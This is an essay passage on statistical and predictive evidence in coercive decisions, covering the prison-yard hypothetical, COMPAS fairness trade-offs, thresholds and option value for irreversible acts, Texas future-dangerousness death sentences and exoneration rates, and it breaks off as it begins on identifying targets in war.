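Even if a group's record is good evidence, it may be the wrong kind of evidence to justify coercing one of its members. Legal philosophers have tested this idea with an imaginary crime. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, while the other hides in a shed. A camera records the attack from too far away to show faces, and there is no other evidence. Prosecutors pick one of the hundred at random and put him on trial.

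If 99% of the prisoners in a group took part in an attack, the probability that any one of them is guilty is 99%. Yet most people feel that a court should acquit a prisoner when this is the only evidence against him. They would convict on the word of an eyewitness who was right less than 99% of the time. *Explaining Evidential Asymmetries* notes that the law professor Charles Nesson introduced the case in 1979. His version had 24 attackers among 25 prisoners. The philosopher Lewis Ross writes that experiments by psychologists have confirmed people's reluctance to convict.

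The figure is high enough for most judges. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 95% or less. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers whether people object to statistical evidence merely because the numbers make the risk of error obvious, while an eyewitness may be just as fallible without anyone stating a percentage. If that were the whole explanation, the objection would be a poor guide to policy, because courts would be favouring other evidence only because its risk of error is harder to see.

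Thomson suggests that people have a more respectable reason for objecting to such evidence, which is that it lacks a suitable causal connection to the crime. In her example, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. The first man is 95% likely to have killed him, but convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong. By contrast, if a witness says that the taxi that caused an accident looked red, she may think so because it was red. Evidence can also be connected to an event by helping to cause it. If a taxi company gave its drivers a party that became a drunken brawl, the party could explain a crash later that night. In the prison yard, the count of 99 has no such connection with the man on trial, because it would have been the same whichever prisoner had hidden in the shed.

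Thomson argues that a causal connection matters, even if it doesn't make the verdict any more likely to be true, because a jury relying on the count alone would be right only by luck. Someone who holds five of a hundred lottery tickets will probably lose, but his friend does not know that he will. A causal connection, where it exists, gives a kind of guarantee. An eyewitness may be mistaken, but if she isn't, the crime produced her testimony. Thomson is sympathetic to the view that a just verdict needs such a guarantee, although she does not claim to have proved it.

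Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject the causal theory of knowledge behind this and ask instead whether a belief is sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. A conviction based on clear footage of the defendant's face passes this test, because if he had stayed out of the attack, the footage would not have shown him attacking anyone and the court would not have convicted him. A conviction based on the count fails, because the court would have had the same statistic, and convicted him on it, even if he had been the man in the shed.

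Enoch and colleagues then argue that courts should not care about sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose parents could choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that also relies on other evidence and convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the less accurate system would be a fetish, and it is hard to disagree.

Their own reason for distrusting the count is about incentives. If a prisoner knows that the court will convict him on the statistic even if he stays out of the attack, the law gives him no reason to stay out. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats that only this argument, not the one about knowledge, was meant to support conclusions about the law of evidence.

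The incentive argument is the stronger of the two accounts, partly because it allows for exceptions. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* observes that courts often accept purely statistical evidence when people sue over exposure to harmful substances. If a chemical raises the cancer rate near a factory, doctors may be unable to tell which patients would have become ill anyway. But the company controls how much it releases, so making it pay based on the statistics still gives it a reason to release less.

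### From past guilt to future danger

The prison yard case concerns a crime that has already happened. Enoch and colleagues mention dangerousness as another example of the problem, but a forecast differs from a verdict in ways that matter for both theories.

On Thomson's account, a forecast can never rest on anything like eyewitness testimony, because no evidence available today can be an effect of next year's assault. It can rest on evidence of a possible cause, such as a prisoner's threat to kill his former wife, because the intention the threat expresses could lead to the killing. Much of a criminal record may qualify too, because Thomson accepts evidence that shares a cause with the crime, and a violent temper could explain both a man's earlier assaults and a later one. The crime rate in the district where he grew up would qualify only if growing up there made him more violent. Her account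 therefore gives a reason to be selective about what goes into a score, but not to reject scores altogether. It cannot supply the guarantee she wanted, because even a man who has made a threat may change his mind.

The sensitivity test is too strict for forecasts. Even if the prisoner were going to hurt nobody after his release, the panel would usually have the same score today. The same goes for a psychiatrist's opinion or a threat that he would never carry out. An attentive warden might notice a change of character that will keep him out of trouble, so her opinion may be somewhat more sensitive than a score based on old convictions. But she could not foresee the chance events on which violence often depends. A state that required sensitivity would have to give up all preventive detention, including detention based on close personal knowledge.

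The incentive argument applies much better here. Louisiana's TIGER score gave Calvin Alexander no credit for his efforts to rehabilitate himself in prison, so the parole rule gave him no reason to make them. Such a score might still discourage people from acquiring a record, as Enoch and colleagues say of evidence about someone's character, but that comes too late to help a man who already has one. A score that includes dynamic factors, such as completed treatment, avoids much of this problem and is just as statistical.

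A court that convicts a defendant also declares that he did something and blames him for it. A panel that forecasts violence claims only a probability, and its statement that "about 30% of men with records like yours were violent" may be exactly true. This removes much of the unease that the prison yard case produces. But the panel then needs a justification for a man's continued detention other than that he deserves it for the crime it predicts.

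### Justifying detention for what has not happened

One justification is that detention prevents more harm than it causes. If the state holds ten men who each have a 30% risk of violence for three more years, it can expect to stop about three of them from being violent. It also imposes 30 years of custody, about 21 of them served by men who would have hurt nobody. Someone might reasonably think the violence is worse than the custody, especially if it would include a killing.

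This calculation does not limit detention to people who have committed crimes. A 19-year-old with no convictions might have the same 30% risk, and the state could lock him up on the same grounds. A defender can reply that a policy of detaining innocent people would frighten everybody, so it would do more harm than good overall. That may be true, but it makes the young man's freedom depend on how other people would feel about losing theirs. Most of us think he has a claim to be left alone even if the public would be happy to have him detained.

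The comparison with quarantine is meant to respect that claim. States confine people who have dangerous infections but have done nothing wrong, and hardly anyone objects in principle. Ferdinand Schoeman argued in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979) that those who accept quarantine should be open to detaining dangerous people in a similar way.

One objection is that a virus spreads whether or not its carrier wants it to, while a violent man has to choose to attack somebody, so confining him like a carrier assumes that he will choose badly. However, quarantine often covers people who have only been near an infected person. They may not be ill, and they could choose to stay at home without being forced to. If we may confine them before finding out whether they are infected or would be careful, a prisoner's ability to choose does not by itself settle whether we may confine him.

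Duration and conditions are a bigger difference. Quarantine usually ends within weeks, and its purpose gives no reason to make people suffer. The exception most like preventive detention is the case of Mary Mallon, a cook in New York who carried typhoid without being ill. The city isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 on condition that she stopped cooking. She went back to it under another name, more people fell ill, and the city confined her from 1915 until she died in 1938. Her second confinement is easier to defend because the city had already tried trusting her. If we take the analogy seriously, it supports detaining someone with a high score only when milder measures would fail, and then in decent conditions rather than an ordinary prison cell, with regular reviews and perhaps compensation.

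The presumption of harmlessness gives the state a reason to distinguish between the prisoner and the 19-year-old. On this view, every adult is entitled to be treated as someone who will not seriously harm others, regardless of statistics, just as a defendant is presumed innocent before trial. Someone who has committed serious violence loses this protection, at least for a time, and the state may then act on a forecast about him. Jean Floud and Warren Young defended a version of this view in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981).

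Critics reply that the convicted man has already been punished for his violence, and that losing the presumption as well is a second punishment. It also seems arbitrary to release a first-time defendant whose risk is 60% while holding a convicted man whose risk is 30%. Defenders can answer that the rule was never meant to depend on risk alone. The convicted man chose to act in a way that gave others a reason to distrust him, and the forecast only helps the state decide whether to use a power that his conduct created. He can also regain the presumption by living peacefully, provided the law lets him show that he has.

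This is the most persuasive of the three justifications, but it covers fewer people than most states detain. It works best for parole, because the court has already imposed the years the prisoner would serve if refused. It works less well for holding someone after his sentence ends, and badly for someone like Alexander, whose offences involved drugs rather than violence. It gives little support for detaining a defendant before trial if he has no earlier conviction for violence. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention, reasoning that it was regulation and not punishment. That reasoning leads back to the quarantine argument and its conditions.

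### Errors that fall unevenly

The complaint about equality became famous in 2016, when ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County showing that the errors tended to disadvantage Black defendants and favour white ones. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

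The company that sold COMPAS replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested, so a judge would have had about the same reason to worry about a flagged defendant of either race.

Both sides had their figures right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why such findings so often occur together. Four quantities describe how a tool performs in any group:

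- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

They are always related as follows:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

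The table shows why, using counts for two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Because 60% of flagged people reoffend, there are two false alarms for every three correct flags. The group with more reoffenders has more correct flags and therefore more false alarms, spread over fewer harmless people. A harmless person in that group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both. Putting the Broward figures into the equation, with recorded base rates of about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, gives false positive rates within about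 a percentage point of those ProPublica found.

The identity proves that if two groups have different base rates, no method of prediction can have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate for both, unless it raises no false alarms or correctly flags nobody. This applies to judges and parole panels as much as to software. Replacing COMPAS with a person, or with a better program that still makes mistakes, would not remove the conflict.

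A tool can appear well calibrated even when the base rates in its data are wrong. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other, the recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. A tool fitted to those records will give the first group higher scores on average and appear well calibrated for both, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

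Earlier researchers had argued that making a tool's error rates more equal would make the public somewhat less safe, because the tool would depart from the most accurate forecast. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that if rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts rearrests less accurately may be no worse at predicting crimes. They also report that models like COMPAS enlarge the racial disparity already in the data. Their reply weakens the claim that fairness must reduce safety. But they acknowledge that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested, so it is also hard to verify that a fairer model predicts real violence better.

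The identity also doesn't settle which kind of equality matters. A judge deciding about one flagged defendant needs the PPV. If she gives the same treatment to everyone with the same probability of offending, groups with different base rates will usually have different false positive rates. To equalise those rates, she would generally have to use different thresholds for different groups, so a Black and a white defendant with the same risk might get different decisions because of their race. Many people would find that unfair, and in the United States it would probably be unlawful.

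The false positive rate is also only an indirect measure of injustice. Suppose the police arrest another 500 harmless people from the first group in the table, and the tool correctly clears them all. There are still 233 false positives, but they now come from 1,000 harmless people instead of 500, so the rate falls from 47% to 23%. The rate looks much fairer, but the people the tool wrongly flagged are no better off, and 500 more people have been arrested for nothing.

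Even so, the unequal burden that ProPublica found is real. If a county jails everyone whom COMPAS flags, harmless Black defendants will go to jail about twice as often as harmless white ones, whatever the explanation. The county can reduce that harm without separate thresholds by raising the threshold for everybody. It can also make a flag lead to something milder than jail, such as a reminder about a court date, since the equation doesn't determine what happens to people after the tool flags them.

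### A ban on prediction from profiling alone

The European Union has written part of the prisoner's complaint into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned using AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and that facts such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt or type of car should not be enough.

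The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This condition resembles Thomson's demand for evidence connected with the crime. According to the preamble, the ban also does not cover software that makes predictions without profiling individuals, such as a tool that uses known trafficking routes to estimate where customs officers might find drugs.

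Most parole tools probably remain legal. The Act allows systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, but classes them as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. A simple checklist whose rules people wrote themselves may not count as an AI system.

The protection the ban gives depends mainly on the word "solely". A score based on a man's own convictions uses facts about his behaviour, but it is still an automated evaluation of his personal data. If a panel can avoid the ban by also reading his file, it could follow the score every time and still comply with the law.

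## How certain a decision must be when the error cannot be undone

Whether the panel relies on the score alone or also reads the whole file, it ends up with an estimate of how likely the prisoner is to be violent. It must then decide whether 30% is enough to keep him in prison. A jury that may sentence someone to death because of what he might do next faces a similar decision, and most people feel the jury should be surer than the panel. How much surer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on whether the jury could wait and find out more.

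### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a person is dangerous. Suppose that acting against a harmless person costs W, and that leaving a dangerous person alone costs M. "Cost" here covers everything that makes the mistake worse than the correct decision, not only money. If the panel detains the prisoner, it makes a mistake only if he is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it releases him, the expected cost is pM. Detention has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which we can rearrange as:

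p > W/(W + M)

| How the two mistakes compare | W:M | Act only above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly acting is ten times as bad | 10:1 | 0.91 |
| They are equally bad | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Missing a threat is four times as bad | 1:4 | 0.20 |

The decision depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life or a year in prison. We can also infer this ratio from a decision. A panel that minimises expected harm and detains the prisoner at a 30% risk of violent offending must regard a missed violent offence as at least 2.3 times as bad as detaining a harmless man for the same period. Its members may well think that, especially if they fear he will kill someone, but panels seldom state it.

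The best-known ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If eleven defendants each have a 10 in 11 chance of being guilty, acquitting them all would free about ten guilty people and spare about one innocent person. If that is roughly an even trade, W is ten times M, and a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. Lawyers have suggested other ratios. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) cites a death penalty version with a hundred guilty people instead of ten, which would raise the threshold to 99%.

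Blackstone was writing about punishment for past crimes. If parole boards applied his ratio to forecasts, they would release almost everyone, because published tools rarely put anyone's risk of violence above 91%. A defender of preventive detention can reply that a guilty man who escapes conviction may never offend again, whereas a missed threat, by definition, goes on to hurt somebody. That is a good reason to think M is larger for forecasts than for verdicts, but we cannot work out from it how much larger.

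Researchers can count the days a harmless man spends in prison, the wages he loses and the injuries a dangerous man inflicts, but no data can settle how many days of one person's freedom are worth as much as another person's broken jaw. Some researchers have asked the public. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, a study of opinion in Japan, cites earlier work by Wu, who found that attitudes to the death penalty shifted when the stated rate of false convictions was somewhere between 1% and 4.1%. But such surveys measure only the risk people will tolerate, and most respondents probably don't expect to be wrongly convicted themselves.

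Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a moral choice, even if they think they are only adjusting software. When Louisiana made parole depend on a low TIGER rating, the line between "low" and "moderate" began to determine how many harmless people the state would hold to prevent one return to prison. A legislature that attaches such a consequence to a rating should at least state the ratio it accepts.

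The formula also assumes p is accurate. If a tool exaggerated risk as badly as Static-99 did in one study, a man with a score of 50% would have an actual risk of about 26%. A panel using a threshold of 50% would believe it was treating the two mistakes as equally bad, but it would in fact be treating a missed offence as almost three times as bad as a needless detention.

### From a night in jail to an execution

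An irreversible error is a wrong decision whose harm cannot be undone or adequately compensated. Nobody can give back lost time, so even a night in jail is partly irreversible. Errors differ in how much harm the authorities can still prevent once they discover the mistake, and in how far they can compensate for the rest.

Someone held overnight by mistake can usually go back to his life the next day, and a modest payment may be enough compensation unless he lost his job because he missed a shift. If a court finds three years into a man's ten-year sentence that he was wrongly convicted, it can spare him the other seven. Money can make up for only part of the three years he served, particularly if his children grew up or his mother died while he was in prison. After a wrongful execution, it is too late to prevent any of the harm, and the authorities can't compensate the person they wronged.

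American judges have long accepted that how sure a court should be depends on whether an error can be undone. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), three justices of the US Supreme Court wrote that death differs more from life imprisonment than a hundred-year sentence does from one of a year or two, and that a death sentence therefore needs more reliable grounds.

The formula partly accounts for this, because a wrongful execution is worse than a wrongful night in jail and so has a larger W. But it compares acting with not acting as if the authorities had to choose once and for all. Often they can wait, learn more and decide later. An irreversible act takes that option away, which is a separate loss that W does not include.

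### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of this option in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Henry (1974, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*) studied decisions that destroy something irreplaceable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or wait and decide in the next period. Development is permanent, and by the next period she will know what each use of the land is worth.

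Suppose the development is a dam that will be worth 20 in the second period, while the untouched valley will be worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances. A planner who considers only the valley's average value, 15, will build the dam at once. If she waits to learn the valley's actual value, she can build if it is 0 and preserve the valley if it is 30, which gives her an average of 25 (half of 20 plus half of 30). Finding out first is therefore worth 5 to her, so she should build now only if the dam would earn more than 5 in the first period.

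Choosing after the facts are known is worth E[max(A, B)], the average of the better option in each case. Choosing beforehand is worth max(E[A], E[B]), the better of the two averages. The first is never smaller than the second. Economists call the difference the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even a planner who is not cautious by temperament and cares only about average returns should wait.

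The argument also requires that the decision can be delayed. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes investments that firms cannot reverse but can delay, and if delay is impossible, there is no option to value. Fisher adds that waiting is worthwhile only because the planner expects to learn something before she decides.

The same reasoning applies to killing someone who may be a threat. Suppose the state can hold a person safely while it reviews his case, at a cost of c, and the review will reveal for certain whether he is dangerous. A wrongful killing costs L. Killing him now has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Waiting costs c, after which the state makes no mistake. Killing now is better only if (1 − p)L is less than c, or:

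p > 1 − c/L

If c is 5 and L is 100, the threshold is 0.95. If the harm from a missed threat were also 100 and the state had to choose at once between killing the man and letting him go, the threshold would be 0.5. The option of safe custody raises it to 0.95, even though the two mistakes are still equally bad. M does not appear in the second formula because a man in safe custody cannot hurt anyone and the review will identify him if he is dangerous.

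Holding him is also better than releasing him at once whenever p is above c/M, which here is 0.05. So the state should wait unless it is more than 95% sure that he is dangerous or more than 95% sure that he isn't.

This example makes killing look easier to justify, because it counts the death of a dangerous person as no loss. It also assumes that the state will kill him if the review goes against him. If the state could keep holding him safely, killing him would save only the cost of his custody.

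### When the review makes mistakes

Real reviews don't reveal the truth for certain. Suppose that a review wrongly confirms a share a of harmless people as dangerous, and wrongly clears a share b of dangerous people, who then go free. Killing now beats waiting for the review and following its result only when:

p > [(1 − a)L − c] / [(1 − a)L + bM]

In the table, c stays at 5, and L and M are both 100. The second row covers a different risk, that a dangerous person kills somebody while in state custody.

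| What can go wrong with waiting | Killing now beats waiting above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| A dangerous person has a 2% chance of killing someone in custody | 0.93 |
| The review confirms half of harmless people as dangerous | 0.90 |
| It confirms a fifth of harmless people and clears a tenth of dangerous ones | 0.83 |
| It confirms nine-tenths of harmless people | 0.50 |

Even a poor review is worth waiting for if the wait does little harm. In the last row, the threshold has fallen to that for an immediate choice, so waiting gains nothing. A review that never cleared a dangerous person would therefore have to save just over one in ten harmless people to justify holding anyone.

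Some existing reviews may fail even that test. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that American appeals are generally limited to procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone. A second hearing that checks only whether the first one followed the rules isn't much of a review for this purpose.

A forecast is also harder to review than a verdict. A DNA test may show years later that another man's DNA was on the weapon, but no test can show whether a prisoner would have attacked someone if he had been free. His years in custody provide some evidence, and his risk will probably fall as he ages. Waiting therefore has a benefit that it lacks in the land example, because it probably reduces the risk as well as providing more information about it.

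The state also cannot easily know that p is above 0.95. Suppose a tool's developers want to show that at least 95% of the people in its small top category are dangerous. Even if every person they followed proved violent, they would need to follow at least 59 people to reject a lower rate at the usual 5% significance level, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. To get those results, somebody would have to release 59 people whom the tool had rated most dangerous.

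### Sentencing people to death for future danger

Texas has come closest to making a death sentence depend entirely on such a forecast. After the US Supreme Court struck down the country's death penalty laws in 1972, the state passed a new one that required a jury to answer two or three questions about anyone it had convicted of capital murder. One was whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. If the jurors answered yes to every question, he was automatically sentenced to death, and if they answered no to any, he got life in prison.

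The forecast of danger usually decided the case. Marquart and colleagues examined 126 people whom Texas sentenced to life after capital murder trials and punishment hearings between 1974 and 1988. For 107 of them (85%), the jury had answered no to the question about danger or could not agree on an answer.

The law required the state to prove its case on each question beyond a reasonable doubt, but it had to prove only "a probability", which one prosecutor explained to jurors as "more than not". On that reading, a juror who was certain that the risk was 51% had to answer yes. The standard of proof governed how sure jurors should be about the risk, while the word "probability" set the threshold for execution at about 0.5, or perhaps lower. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if executing a man who would have hurt nobody is no worse than sparing one who goes on to commit violence, which need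 not mean murder.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) is the leading case on the evidence for forecasts of future violence. A jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. His four earlier convictions, for drugs and illegal possession of firearms, were all nonviolent. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him, John Holbrook and James Grigson, listened to a hypothetical description of a man with his history and testified that he would be a continuing threat. Grigson put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury took an hour to decide.

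The American Psychiatric Association told the court that about two in three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. The majority did not dispute the figure but allowed the testimony. They reasoned that the court had already accepted future danger as a ground for execution, that judges and parole boards make such forecasts every day, and that defence lawyers could expose bad experts by cross-examining them and calling their own witnesses. Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at his trial, and Texas offered poor defendants $500 for investigation and expert witnesses combined.

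The comparison with bail and parole is the weakest part of this reasoning. A judge setting bail may be making the same kind of forecast as a Texas jury, and may be wrong just as often, but the harm from her mistake can usually be stopped within weeks. Justice Harry Blackmun made a similar point in his dissent, writing that he could accept such testimony in a lawsuit about money but not when someone's life was at stake.

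If one forecast in three is right, p is about 0.33, and the first formula supports execution only if a missed threat is at least twice as bad as a needless execution. Texas could instead have kept Barefoot in prison, but it executed him in 1984. Perlin et al. (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, call the ruling the court's most roundly criticised decision on criminal procedure in modern times.

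Texas has changed its law since then, but it kept the question about whether the defendant will be dangerous. In 1991 the legislature dropped the questions about whether the killing was deliberate or provoked, and added one that lets jurors spare a defendant because of his character or background. Since 2005 the alternative to death has been life without parole. That makes the prediction of danger even harder to justify, because a prisoner who will never be released can threaten only people in the prison.

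Two later cases limited the evidence jurors could hear about future danger, but neither settled how probable that danger had to be. In *Coble v. State* (2010), Texas's highest criminal court ruled that the jury should not have heard a psychiatrist's forecast because prosecutors had not shown that his method was reliable. It upheld the death sentence anyway, citing other evidence of danger, although Billie Coble had gone 18 years on death row without a disciplinary report. Texas executed him in 2019. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled for Duane Buck, whose own lawyers had called an expert who believed that being Black made Buck statistically more likely to be violent. A calibrated risk score would be better evidence than Grigson's certainty, but jurors would still have to decide what probability was high enough.

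### What the condemned prisoners went on to do

When someone is executed because a jury predicted he would remain dangerous, no one can find out whether the prediction was right. But between 1974 and 1988, 92 people left death row in Texas alive, mostly because appeal courts had found fault with how judges chose juries or admitted evidence. Juries had predicted that all 92 would be a continuing threat. Marquart and colleagues compared them with the 107 people who had received life sentences after juries did not make that prediction.

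Ninety of the 92 joined the general prison population, where they spent just over six years on average. They committed 1.6 serious violent offences per 100 prisoners a year, compared with 2.6 for the 107 and 11.7 for the state's prisoners overall. Most never spent time in solitary confinement, and one earned a psychology degree with honours.

Two of them killed again. Noe Beltran, a gang member, took part in the murder of another prisoner in 1988. Kenneth Stogsdill left prison in 1980 after a court overturned his murder conviction for lack of evidence, and five years later he was convicted of a similar killing in California. Only twelve of the group, including Stogsdill, were released, which is too few to estimate how the others would have behaved outside.

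Apart from Stogsdill's crime, the study reports nine serious violent incidents among the 92, all in prison, so at least 82 people had no serious violence on record after leaving death row. If we consider only killings, executing all 92 would have prevented two murders and killed 90 people who did not kill again. On grounds of danger alone, that would be worthwhile only if a murder were at least 45 times as bad as a needless execution.

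The jurors may have been slightly better than chance. Juries had predicted that 19 other prisoners would be dangerous, but spared them the death penalty because of their answer to a different question. Four of these 19 (21%) were violent in prison, compared with 10 of the 85 (12%) whom juries had judged not to be a threat. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck. A prediction that none of these 104 prisoners would be violent would have been right for 87% of them, while the juries were right for 76%.

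Prison probably prevented some violence, and 78 of the 92 were still there when the study ended, which limits what we can learn from it about their danger to the public. This matters less for judging the death sentences, because the alternative to execution was prison, not freedom. Courts had mostly lifted those sentences to correct legal errors, so they had not picked out the safest prisoners, although those whose sentences survived appeal may have differed in other ways. An earlier study of Texas prisoners spared by the 1972 ruling also found that most were model inmates, though one murdered again while on parole.

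Texas made the forecast a condition of execution, so its accuracy matters even though all these people except the wrongly convicted had committed murder. Some readers will object that killing the murderers would not have been a mistake even if they were harmless, but that is an argument about what they deserve, and it doesn't depend on a forecast.

### Innocent people on death row

Grigson predicted that Randall Dale Adams would commit crimes in the future, and the jury sentenced Adams to death. The state commuted the sentence to life, and Adams later left prison after evidence emerged that another man had committed the murder. Adams was probably innocent of it. Errors about guilt are different from errors about danger, but a mistake about who committed a crime also affects any forecast that relies on that crime.

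The best estimate of how often American courts sentence innocent people to death comes from Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. They followed the 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. Legal proceedings begun by the end of 2004 exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. That figure understates the rate of false convictions, because many had been on death row for only a short time. More than a third were also still in prison after their sentences or convictions had been changed, and few people were looking for mistakes in their cases.

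Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method for studies that follow people for different lengths of time. They estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death would eventually be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution indefinitely, and they regard this figure as conservative. By contrast, Justice Antonin Scalia had written in 2006 that American convictions were wrong 0.027% of the time. He took this figure from a calculation that divided the known exonerations, nearly all for murder and rape, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary and drug possession that hardly anyone re-examines.

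The 4.1% figure covers only errors about guilt, so we can't add it to the errors in Texas's forecasts. But it is hard to reconcile with the maxim about a hundred guilty people going free. If juries convicted only when the probability of guilt was above 99%, and judged that probability correctly, fewer than 1% of people sentenced to death would be innocent.

The study also gives unusually direct evidence for the value of waiting. Exonerated people were cleared an average of 10.1 years after conviction. A state that executed everyone sentenced to death within five years would have killed many of them before the evidence came to light.

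Exoneration depended on the threat of execution as well as on time. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those still on death row. Lawyers and courts work hardest on a case while someone's life depends on it. The Death Penalty Information Center quotes Samuel Gross as saying that most undiscovered innocent people were resentenced to life in prison "and then forgotten".

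Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the economists Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the planner decided. But on death row, how much anyone learns depends on the decision, and moving a prisoner off death row can end the search for mistakes. A state that replaces execution with life imprisonment gains the full value of waiting only if it also pays people to keep looking for mistakes.

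### When the other mistake is also irreversible

The most obvious objection is that a missed threat can kill too. Beltran helped to murder a prisoner after a court had overturned his first death sentence because it thought the evidence of future danger was too weak. If releasing a dangerous man may lead to an innocent person's death, M is as irreversible as W.

The finality of death therefore does not mean that a decision to kill always requires near certainty. If the only choices are to kill a man or let him go, and either mistake would result in one innocent death, the first formula sets the threshold at 0.5. To raise it, we would have to argue that it is worse for the state to kill an innocent person than to fail to prevent a murder. Many people believe that, but they need a moral argument for it, because death is equally final in both cases.

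The argument from waiting still holds despite the objection because it relies on a third choice, safe custody, which protects the possible victim as well as the prisoner. When custody is less than safe, as it was for Beltran's victim, the risk counts as a harm of waiting and lowers the threshold a little, as in the second row of the earlier table. The risk would lower the threshold much more in a prison that could not control its gangs, although a state could often deal with that more cheaply by improving the prison.

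Long detention is a harder problem because years lost in custody cannot be returned either. A weight of 5 might be reasonable for a few months, but not for 40 years. If a panel considers one violent offence as bad as four years of needless custody, it would need a 20% chance that a man would otherwise be violent within the year to hold him for that year. To hold him for three years without review, it would need a 43% chance of violence over those three years, and for ten years, a 71% chance over the ten. On these weights, the prisoner with a 30% risk over three years should be released.

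The authorities can also hide a serious harm by considering it one year at a time. If they decide every year that one more year of detention adds little harm, a man who poses no threat may be held for 30 years. The panel must therefore be able to release him at each review, and it must consider how long he has already been held. If harm to one person becomes harder to justify the longer it goes on, his next year in detention should count for more than his first. A calculation based only on future consequences would leave out the years he has already served because they cannot be given back.

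The value of information can favour releasing a prisoner. A panel learns much more about how a man behaves outside prison by releasing him under supervision than by keeping him inside, and the authorities can recall him if he starts to drink or threatens his former wife. Recall comes too late if he kills someone before they notice a problem, so this works best when the likely offence is minor or has warning signs. Still, it goes against the usual assumption that detention is the cautious choice while the facts are uncertain.

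Finally, some decisions can't wait. A prison officer who sees one man running at another with a knife has no safe way to hold him while she investigates. Pindyck's condition fails, and she has to compare the two possible mistakes directly, which may justify force at a probability well below 0.95. Soldiers often face the same problem. But a threat can be serious without being imminent, and someone who claims there is no time should be able to say what would happen if they waited.

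The case for waiting therefore applies most strongly to people already in custody. It counts against executing anyone because of a forecast, and against life sentences that rule out review, since the state could hold someone just as long and still let him show that he had changed. It also counts against killing a suspect whom the authorities could arrest, or keep watching without much risk to others. If they keep watching, they have to include the chance of losing sight of him among the risks of waiting.

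## Identifying who may be killed in war

The case for waiting is weaker in war, because a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter without first trying to capture him or showing that he was about to shoot. The drone operator watching the man in the field therefore has to work out who the man is and what he is doing now, perhaps in less than a minute, but does not need to forecast what he will do over the next three years.

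### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants and other military targets. They must do everything feasible to check a target beforehand, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

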